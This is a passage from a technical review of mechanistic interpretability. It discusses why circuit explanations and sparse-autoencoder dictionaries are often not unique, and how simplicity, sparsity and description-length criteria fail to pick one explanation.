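Some of these explanations are little more than rewordings of each other. For example, two of the four algorithms in the second network use the same neurons for the same two signals and differ only in whether each signal is negated. Others clearly conflict because they assign different gates to the same neuron or put the same gate in different places.

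Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates because the team had to skip the larger circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

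### Choosing the simplest survivor

Méloux and colleagues considered choosing among the surviving explanations by preferring the sparsest circuit, but doubted that this would be enough. They asked why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation for using one more neuron, and reported that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. This is partly because some explanations have the same number of parts. One circuit in the second network has 24 interpretations, and each assigns one gate to each of the same five neurons, so all 24 have five parts.

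Some ties between explanations cannot be broken by any reasonable measure of simplicity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. A small network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1, so the output always equals X. A circuit may keep both parts, one or neither, with any missing part fixed at zero.

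| Parts in the circuit | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits match the network on both inputs, and the two smallest are A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged but turns one of these explanations into the other. Any criterion, whether based on parts, bits or anything else, must therefore score the two explanations equally unless it arbitrarily favors one label.

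The last two columns show what happens when we force A or B to 1 while X is 0. When we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that contains only A in the same way. Only the largest explanation passes every test, and a rule of keeping the smallest faithful circuit would have discarded it.

### When simplicity is the right remedy

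*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to distinguish two reasons why evidence may fail to single out an explanation. One is underspecification, where many models fit the available data equally well. A probe with 1,000 weights can usually fit 500 labelled examples perfectly in countless ways, most of which will fail on new data. It helps to restrict the allowed explanations, for example by limiting the probe to a few weights. A preference for simplicity is therefore a sensible response to underspecification, which mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that predict something from activations.

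The other reason is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. Restricting which explanations are allowed does not help, because the redundancy is in the network itself. Researchers need richer interventions, such as forcing single parts of the network to unusual values. Each added intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that correctly predict every result. Overdetermination mainly affects circuits and other causal methods.

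In the example with A and B, the interventions to try were obvious. In a large network, a pathway may take over only in certain contexts. Finding interventions that reveal such a pathway is an open problem. Interchange interventions would have eliminated both one-part explanations above, but when Méloux and colleagues used them on the XOR network, 159 placements remained.

### How the vocabulary changes the ranking

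*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives an XOR network simple enough to check by hand. Of its three hidden neurons, h₁ copies input x₁, h₂ copies input x₂, and h₃ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than ½.

In the post, two students explain this network. Alice reads h₁ − h₃ as "x₁ but not x₂" and h₂ − h₃ as "x₂ but not x₁". These signals add up to h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, so the output is 1 when either is true, and she concludes that the last neuron is an OR gate. Bob reads 1 − h₃ as "not both" and h₁ + h₂ − h₃ as "at least one". His signals add up to one more than Alice's, so the output is 1 only when both are true, and he concludes that the last neuron is an AND gate. Both explanations are right about every input, and both pass every interchange intervention on their signals, because the output depends only on the sum of the two signals.

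We can try to choose between them by counting gates, but the count depends on which gates we allow. Suppose that the vocabulary is AND, OR and NOT-BOTH. Bob needs one of each. Alice has to build "but not" out of other gates, which brings her total to four. With a vocabulary of OR, NOT and BUT-NOT, Alice needs three gates, while Bob has to build AND out of two others and needs four. (As in the enumeration by Méloux and colleagues, "both" and "not both" count here as one signal with its labels exchanged.)

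| Gates allowed | Alice's explanation | Bob's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT-BOTH | 4 gates | 3 gates |
| OR, NOT, BUT-NOT | 3 gates | 4 gates |

Either vocabulary can express any logical operation, so neither is defective.

People sometimes answer this objection with the invariance theorem, the result behind the claim that a change of language shifts Kolmogorov complexity only by a constant. If K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the complexities of an object x in two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

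|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

This is because a program written in one language will run in the other if we put a translator of fixed length in front of it. So if one explanation is more than 2c bits shorter than another in the first language, it is also shorter in the second.

Alice's and Bob's explanations differ by only a handful of bits, far fewer than a translator may take up, so the theorem does not settle which is simpler. The theorem also applies only to shortest programs, not to counts of gates, neurons or latents. Changing between the two vocabularies above can at most triple a gate count, because any gate in one can be replaced by three or fewer gates from the other. But tripling is enough to reverse a ranking of three against four. Even where the theorem does fix the ranking, it gives no reason to think that the shorter explanation is the true one.

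### Larger networks

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But they had made those layers as narrow as the ones in the XOR network, so this is limited evidence about whether only networks with a handful of neurons have so many valid circuits.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2, an early language model. In their main task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit favoured the right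 name every time. This standard is lenient, because a circuit only has to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three, they could still find another good circuit.

Similar redundancy appears among neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons in small language models and overwrote their activations to change the model's preferred answer to a question. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it. This happened mostly when the model had been less sure of its answer.

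Researchers disagree about whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a sequence-copying task from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one set of words generally also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections found with most sets of words recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that the search method picks more or less at random from a family of interchangeable circuits.

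Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, came to the opposite view after varying the search settings on GPT-2, using only settings from published work. Of the 7,561 combinations of settings that produced a circuit, 41% attributed the naming task mainly to widely distributed connections in early layers, and 28% to a few connections in late layers. The circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with one mechanism described in different ways. Both studies could be right about their own case, because they used different tasks and models, and Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input while Mahale varied the method.

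### Explanations of random networks

A simple, readable explanation may also describe nothing the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomized weights. Another language model wrote a short description of what activated each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated it.

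For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word with fresh random noise every time it appeared. They suggest that language consists of many elements that each occur rarely, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this structure. If so, the descriptions accurately describe the text rather than the network.

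Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores missed. Latents from randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while latents from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. They stress that SAEs may well find learned features in trained networks, but they object to using readability scores as proof of this.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did not change the network but randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE with parts kept at or near their random starting values could score 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. On a test of whether latents allow precise edits to the model, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

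*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study, in which a standard analysis detected responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The remedy it proposes is to compare every result with randomised networks. Researchers apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights, and count how many copies, r, score at least as well as the real network. The probability of so good a result by chance is then at most about

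p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Comparing probes with ones trained on randomised copies of a model can change conclusions considerably. In BERT, another early language model, probes on every layer could tell whether a film review was positive with better accuracy than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. The comparison isolates what training has added, so the other layers may still contain the information, much of which is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

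However, it cannot make an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These explanations are not illusions, because the networks really do compute the gate.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

A realist will reply that the network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not current tests can find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* grants that this may be true, but a realist who claims to have found the algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the other candidates. The case of the permutation networks is somewhat encouraging for realists, because a fuller account eventually reconciled the two rival explanations.

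Pragmatists care less about uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. This seems right for Alice and Bob, whose explanations make the same predictions even under interchange interventions. It seems less right for the network with two pathways, because someone who believed the explanation containing only A would expect removing A to stop the behaviour, when B would continue to produce it. Pragmatists therefore have to say what an explanation will be used for before they can call it good enough, since one that predicts outputs adequately can still be dangerous as a guide to repairs.

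Many philosophers of science doubt that a complex system has one correct breakdown into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to biology, where a neuron's firing is a single step in one explanation and a whole mechanism of ion channels in another. Neither level is more real, and the researcher's question determines which one matters. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point formally. Its interpretations are always relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so a circuit has more than one, including the trivial interpretation that repeats the circuit.

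This is a good reason not to expect one explanation to serve every purpose, but it does not account for most of what Méloux and colleagues found, because they held the purpose and the kind of description fixed. Their rival explanations all use logic gates to explain the same answers from the same few neurons, so we cannot decide among them by choosing a level of description.

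## Sparse autoencoders: few active features as a measure of simplicity

Under superposition, a layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions. Different mixtures of concepts can then produce the same activations, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. In the example with three colours in two dimensions, red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (−0.5, 0.87) could mean that only green is present, with strength 1. But the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the activations unchanged. Strengths of 1 for red, 2 for green and 1 for blue give the same activations, as do infinitely many other mixtures.

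Green by itself has the fewest active concepts of the mixtures without negative strengths. It is also the best guess if each colour is rarely present, because three rare colours seldom appear together. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared this to compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a shorter list of measurements. This is possible only because most of the numbers are zero. If a network stores concepts in superposition and each is rarely present, the sparsest accurate code for its activations should recover them. This argument made sparsity the field's working measure of simplicity.

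The argument applies to codes for a network's activations, not to sparsity in general. Bricken and colleagues had also tried training networks whose own neurons were sparsely active, even with only one firing at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that a network has a single on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If the neuron fires for only one word, the network can predict that word with certainty but must give the other three equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the words, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the neuron with two meanings gives better predictions. SAEs minimise squared error instead, which need not reward this kind of mixing.

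### One activation vector by hand

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activations a into a list f, which holds one activation for each latent in the dictionary. The decoder turns f into an approximation â of the original activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc and W_dec are grids of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so â is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

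L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between a and â. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0. But this count changes in jumps, which gives no useful gradient for training, so early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' activations, known as L1.

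Suppose an SAE has learned the three colour directions and also uses them as encoder weights, with constants of zero and λ = 0.1. It receives the activations (0.8, 0.05), which are mostly red. The encoder multiplies these activations by each direction, which gives 0.8 for red, −0.36 for green and −0.44 for blue, and ReLU leaves only red. The decoder then returns 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0), which misses the second coordinate by 0.05. The table compares this code with two others.

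| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0.83, green 0.06 | (0.8, 0.05) | 0 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Red 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.080 | 0.0825 |
| Red 0.75 | (0.75, 0) | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.080 |

The exact code has the highest loss, because the penalty for a second active latent outweighs the small error it removes. The last row has the lowest loss, although its value for red is too small. An L1 penalty shrinks every activation like this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. With either design, someone has to choose the dictionary size and how sparse the code should be.

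### What the SAEs of 2023 and 2024 found

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the latent was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. No neuron was as specific to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

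To find out whether such latents were typical, one of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each score reflected how confidently the researcher could state what activated the latent or neuron, and how well its activations and effects fitted that statement. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the researcher could not form a hypothesis. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest activations.

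They also automated the scoring by having the language model Claude write the descriptions and predict activations from them. In a further test, Claude used each description to judge which words the latent or neuron made the model under study more likely to produce next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar gains in readability over comparable methods, and described an ambitious hope that a complete list of a model's features might one day guarantee that the model will not deceive people. The method reached commercial models in 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted readable latents from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million ever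 became active.

Automated scoring can give a high score to a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responds to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case where the latent is active, even though it also covers many where the latent is inactive. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. High scores are also weak evidence about what a network has learned, since SAEs on randomised networks can score about as well as SAEs on trained networks.

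Gao and colleagues found that sparser codes were easier to describe in terms of word patterns. But codes with more active latents were, up to a point, better at capturing concepts the researchers expected to find, such as sentiment or language.

### The cost in faithfulness

An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. Researchers measure how much the errors affect the model's predictions by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

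The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure. This measure takes the damage done by setting all the activations to zero and reports how much of it the SAE's reconstruction avoids. Zeroing the activations at that point in a model ruins its predictions, so even a poor reconstruction avoids most of the damage. Bricken and colleagues used a measure of this kind when they reported that their 4,096 latents recovered 79% of their layer's contribution. The comparison with computing power is more informative because it shows that an explanation using only the GPT-4 SAE's latents describes a much weaker model than GPT-4.

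### Splitting, absorption and composition

The loss is lower when a dictionary gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents, whether or not its latents match the concepts the network uses. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of distortion that result, all of which get worse as dictionaries grow.

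Feature splitting breaks a general concept into special cases. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of these also encodes that the character is a punctuation mark, so one active latent represents what would otherwise take two. But the larger dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general, even if the network uses that concept.

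Composition merges independent concepts into single latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent, such as "blue square". The second dictionary is sparser, but it has more latents and hides that colour and shape vary separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 100 latents instead of 20.

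Feature absorption leaves a general latent in place but makes it unreliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to represent words that start with S. It activated on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead.

This happens because one merged latent can incur a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both concepts have strength 1. Two separate latents each have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the merged latent never adds "starts with S" where it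 doesn't apply, and the general "starts with S" latent can be inactive on that word without making the reconstruction worse.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the first-letter information had moved into the "short" latent. Removing this latent greatly weakened the model's tendency to name S as the word's first letter. When they first erased the "starts with S" direction from the latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. They also trained an SAE on artificial data with four known concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one concept could occur only together with another.

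"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Because absorption lowers the loss, better training with the same loss will not remove it. In safety monitoring, a latent that appears to detect deception could fail to activate wherever a more specific latent activates instead, and someone who looked only at examples that activate it would never see these failures.

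### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true basic units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are indivisible. They tested completeness and indivisibility in separate experiments on GPT-2.

To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues used stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error increases, the two dictionaries overlap, and the stitched SAE represents the same information twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by how closely their directions matched any in the smaller dictionary, after checking that this similarity predicted the effect on the error reasonably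 well.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text where that latent was active, so the smaller SAE was missing some information altogether. Many of the other latents in the larger SAE represented the same information as the smaller one more sparsely. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggests that they combine those latents.

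To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large dictionary. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the latent out of five candidates 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

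The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the meta-latents may leave out much of what distinguishes a latent. Training for sparsity shapes the meta-latents too, so they are not necessarily more basic than the latents they replace. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found the true units and are unsure whether any exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

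Bricken and colleagues had interpreted splitting more favourably. They conjectured that a network's features come in clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster while a larger one shows its members. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes describe the same features at different levels of detail, so there is less need to find the correct size.

Some of their evidence supports this. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The next largest had three: one responded mainly to letters in base64, another to digits, and a third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They first saw no point in separating letters from digits, but then found a reason in how the model receives text. Adjacent digits are grouped into a single unit, so the unit after it cannot start with a digit. The latent for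 digits lowered the probability of digits coming next, which showed that the finer latents had captured a real difference in the model's predictions. Chanin and colleagues likewise see no problem when a latent for words that start with L splits into one for capitals and one for lower case, since both are easy to identify and either version may be more useful.

The comparison with maps is less convincing for the other distortions. A small-scale map leaves out streets, but the 657 new latents show that a small dictionary may leave out the equivalent of whole regions. Absorption is worse, because the general latent appears to cover cases it misses. Composition at least leaves readable latents, but it hides that the concepts it combines are independent.

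### The wrong level of sparsity

Changing the number of active latents can also distort a dictionary, even if its size stays the same. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this with artificial activations built from known concepts. One test used five concepts, with two present on average. An SAE that used two latents on average recovered all five. When they started an SAE from this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 latents on average, training moved it away from the solution. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four, and the latents for those four each absorbed a little of it.

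A small example shows how mixing concepts in one latent can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose that concepts A and B have directions at right angles and always have strength 1 when present. Both are present 60% of the time, only A 20% of the time and only B 20% of the time. The dictionary has two latents, but only one may be active at a time. With one latent for A and one for B, the squared error is 1 whenever both concepts are present, for an average of 0.6. If we replace the latent for A with one that points halfway between A and B, the error falls to zero when both are present and rises to 0.5 when only A is, for an average of 0.1. The second dictionary reconstructs the data much better, but it no longer contains a latent for A.

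In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one on such a plot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the code is too sparse, small changes away from the correct dictionary can always reduce the error, so training will move away from it even if it starts there.

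Latents also mix concepts that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component for Harry Potter. They suspect this mixing helps explain why attempts to control models by activating single latents have often worked poorly, since activating one latent would change many concepts at once.

Having too many active latents also causes mixing, but in their tests many latents remained correct, whereas having too few spoiled all of them. The damage from having too many can still be severe. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an artificial test in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the concepts with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50.

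Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of the correct sparsity. They used the average similarity between latents, because latents that mix the same concepts point in similar directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct level of sparsity. In two small language models, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and sparse probes built from the latents also worked best near 200. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents. This measure is more useful for ruling out codes that are much too sparse than for finding the best level, because similarity sometimes stays low over a wide range. A single level also may not suit the whole dictionary, since at 750 active latents, some latents in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

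### Very large activations

In many language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. They can be so large that 99.9% of the variation in a layer lies along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that these activations distort both the dictionaries and the measures researchers use to judge them.

Suppose the large direction is (1, 0), with strength 100. One latent pointing along it can reproduce the activations exactly. Two tilted latents, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), can also do so if each has an activation of 83.3, because their second coordinates cancel. A TopK encoder limits how many latents are active but not how strongly, so with 64 latents available, neither solution has an advantage. Different training runs produce different sets of tilted latents. Removing one of the two tilted latents would leave (50,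 −66.7) or (50, 66.7), with a large second coordinate that was not in the original activations.

Tilted latents therefore look very important when researchers rank latents by how much removing them worsens the model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point. In the five worst-affected models, the number without a match ranged from about 44 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for latents chosen at random. Researchers who began with the top-ranked latents would mostly be studying latents that depend on the SAE's random starting point.

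The usual measure of reconstruction is misleading for a related reason. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation in the activations. But only about 0.11% of the variation lay outside the large direction, and the SAE missed a third of that. Because the missed part was only about 0.04% of the total variation, the error barely lowered the overall score.

To fix this, they remove the large direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing the models' activations with the SAE's output also did up to 44% less damage. But across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred, so most of the general instability remained. In three of the ten models they tested, including both Gemma models, the problem at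 the top of the ranking was either absent or weak enough that important latents recurred as often as others.

Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK encoder also made the dictionaries more repeatable. In GPT-2, it raised the share of top latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in the number of active latents or the error. In the example above, the single latent has a total activation of 100 and the two tilted ones have 167, so L1 favours the single latent, while a limit of 64 active latents treats the two solutions as equal. The penalty helped even though the field had largely moved from penalising the sum of activations to limiting the number of active latents, which is closer to what people mean by sparsity.

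### Changing what the loss rewards

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, which trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first few latents, and each larger one adds more, up to the full dictionary. Each has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and the loss is the sum of their errors.

In models trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", because a new latent responded to that name instead. Nesting penalizes this because, if the general latent belongs to a small dictionary and the "Lily" latent doesn't, the small dictionary can represent "Lily" as female only if the general latent stays active.

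On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and composition than standard SAEs, and did better on tests of finding and erasing specific concepts. Their performance often held steady or improved as dictionaries grew, while other designs got worse. But their reconstruction error was slightly larger at the same sparsity, so they would rank below standard SAEs if judged only by error and the number of active latents.

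*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) changed a different rule by letting latents take either sign. Standard latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them for opposites such as male and female. With signed latents, one could respond positively to "man" and negatively to "woman". Zhu and colleagues report better reconstruction and readability across four language models. But negative values also allow undesirable sparse codes. In the colour example, red and green together give (0.5, 0.87), the exact opposite of blue, so the sparsest code for "red and green" would be "minus one blue".

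Later work suggests that nesting remains competitive but does not fully solve the problem. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges latents in an explicit hierarchy, and its SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption and slightly worse on composition. Both performed much better than TopK. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not fully remove the distortions. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that researchers use "absorption" to mean several things. The reported improvement concerns whether a latent fails to activate on some members of its concept, not whether the dictionary contains a latent for the general concept at all.

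Matryoshka SAEs improve on standard ones by adding an assumption about how general and specific concepts relate, which a count of active latents cannot capture. Other researchers have proposed replacing the count with the length of the description that an SAE provides.

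## Choosing an autoencoder by the length of its description

The number of active latents does not reflect the size of the dictionary. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed judging an SAE by the total number of bits needed to communicate a network's activations to a fixed accuracy. They prefer the SAE with the shortest description among those that reach this accuracy, so sparsity is valuable only to the extent that it saves bits.

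### Counting the bits

Suppose we want to send a friend a layer's activations on a large body of text. We could send every number, or we could send one copy of the SAE's decoder and, for each word, a short list of the active latents and their strengths. The friend would use the decoder to turn each list back into approximate activations. Statisticians call this second method a two-part code. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare it to sending a program's source code together with the compiler needed to run it.

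Naming one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of latents we can tell apart. If L0 latents are active and each value takes B bits, the list costs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The true cost can be lower, because the order of the list doesn't matter and common latents could have shorter names.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this formula to a published SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active. At 7 bits per value, the code takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variation in the activations.

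Their definition of description length includes the bits for the decoder, but their calculations leave these bits out. They reason that we send the decoder only once, so the number of bits it adds per token becomes negligible as the data grow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later made the same simplification in their framework of explanatory virtues, where they measure an SAE explanation's conciseness by the bits needed for the latents alone.

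### The cost of the dictionary

A hypothetical example shows when this shortcut is safe. A layer has 768 activations, every number takes 8 bits, and two SAEs have equal reconstruction error. The smaller SAE has 24,576 latents with 65 active, and the larger has a million latents with 20 active. Sending one vector (the layer's 768 activations on one token) directly takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. The smaller SAE's code takes 65 × (8 + 14.6), or about 1,470 bits, and the larger one's takes 20 × (8 + 19.9), or about 560.

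But each latent's direction is also a list of 768 numbers, which takes another 6,144 bits. The smaller dictionary therefore takes about 151 million bits and the larger one 6.1 billion. The table divides these totals among the vectors we send.

| Bits per vector | Sent directly | 24,576 latents, 65 active | 1 million latents, 20 active | One latent per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 6,144 | 1,470 | 560 | 20 to 30 |
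| With dictionary, 1 million vectors | 6,144 | 1,620 | 6,700 | 6,164 |
| With dictionary, 1 billion vectors | 6,144 | 1,470 | 565 | 6,174 |

With a million vectors, the dictionary adds about 150 bits per vector for the smaller SAE and 6,144 for the larger one, which makes the larger SAE worse than sending the activations directly. The two SAEs break even at about 6.6 million vectors, and with a billion, the larger one gives a much shorter description. If we leave the dictionary out of the description length, there is little penalty for making it larger. Doubling the smaller dictionary adds only one bit per active latent, so it shortens the code if it reduces the number of active latents from 65 to 62.

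The last column shows the limiting case, a dictionary with one latent for each vector in the data. This is the sparsest code possible, and naming the right latent takes only 20 bits for a million vectors or 30 for a billion. But the dictionary is a copy of the data, so every vector still takes 6,144 bits to store, plus the bits to name its latent, and the code saves nothing. More data doesn't help, because the dictionary grows at the same rate.

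Ayonrinde and colleagues reject this case without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary. They imagine one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, which is about 10⁶⁰² latents, and report a description length of 13,993 bits per token. When a reader questioned this figure in the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and colleagues explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits for naming a latent by the 7 bits for its value. But their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits, still more than the 1,405 for the published SAE.

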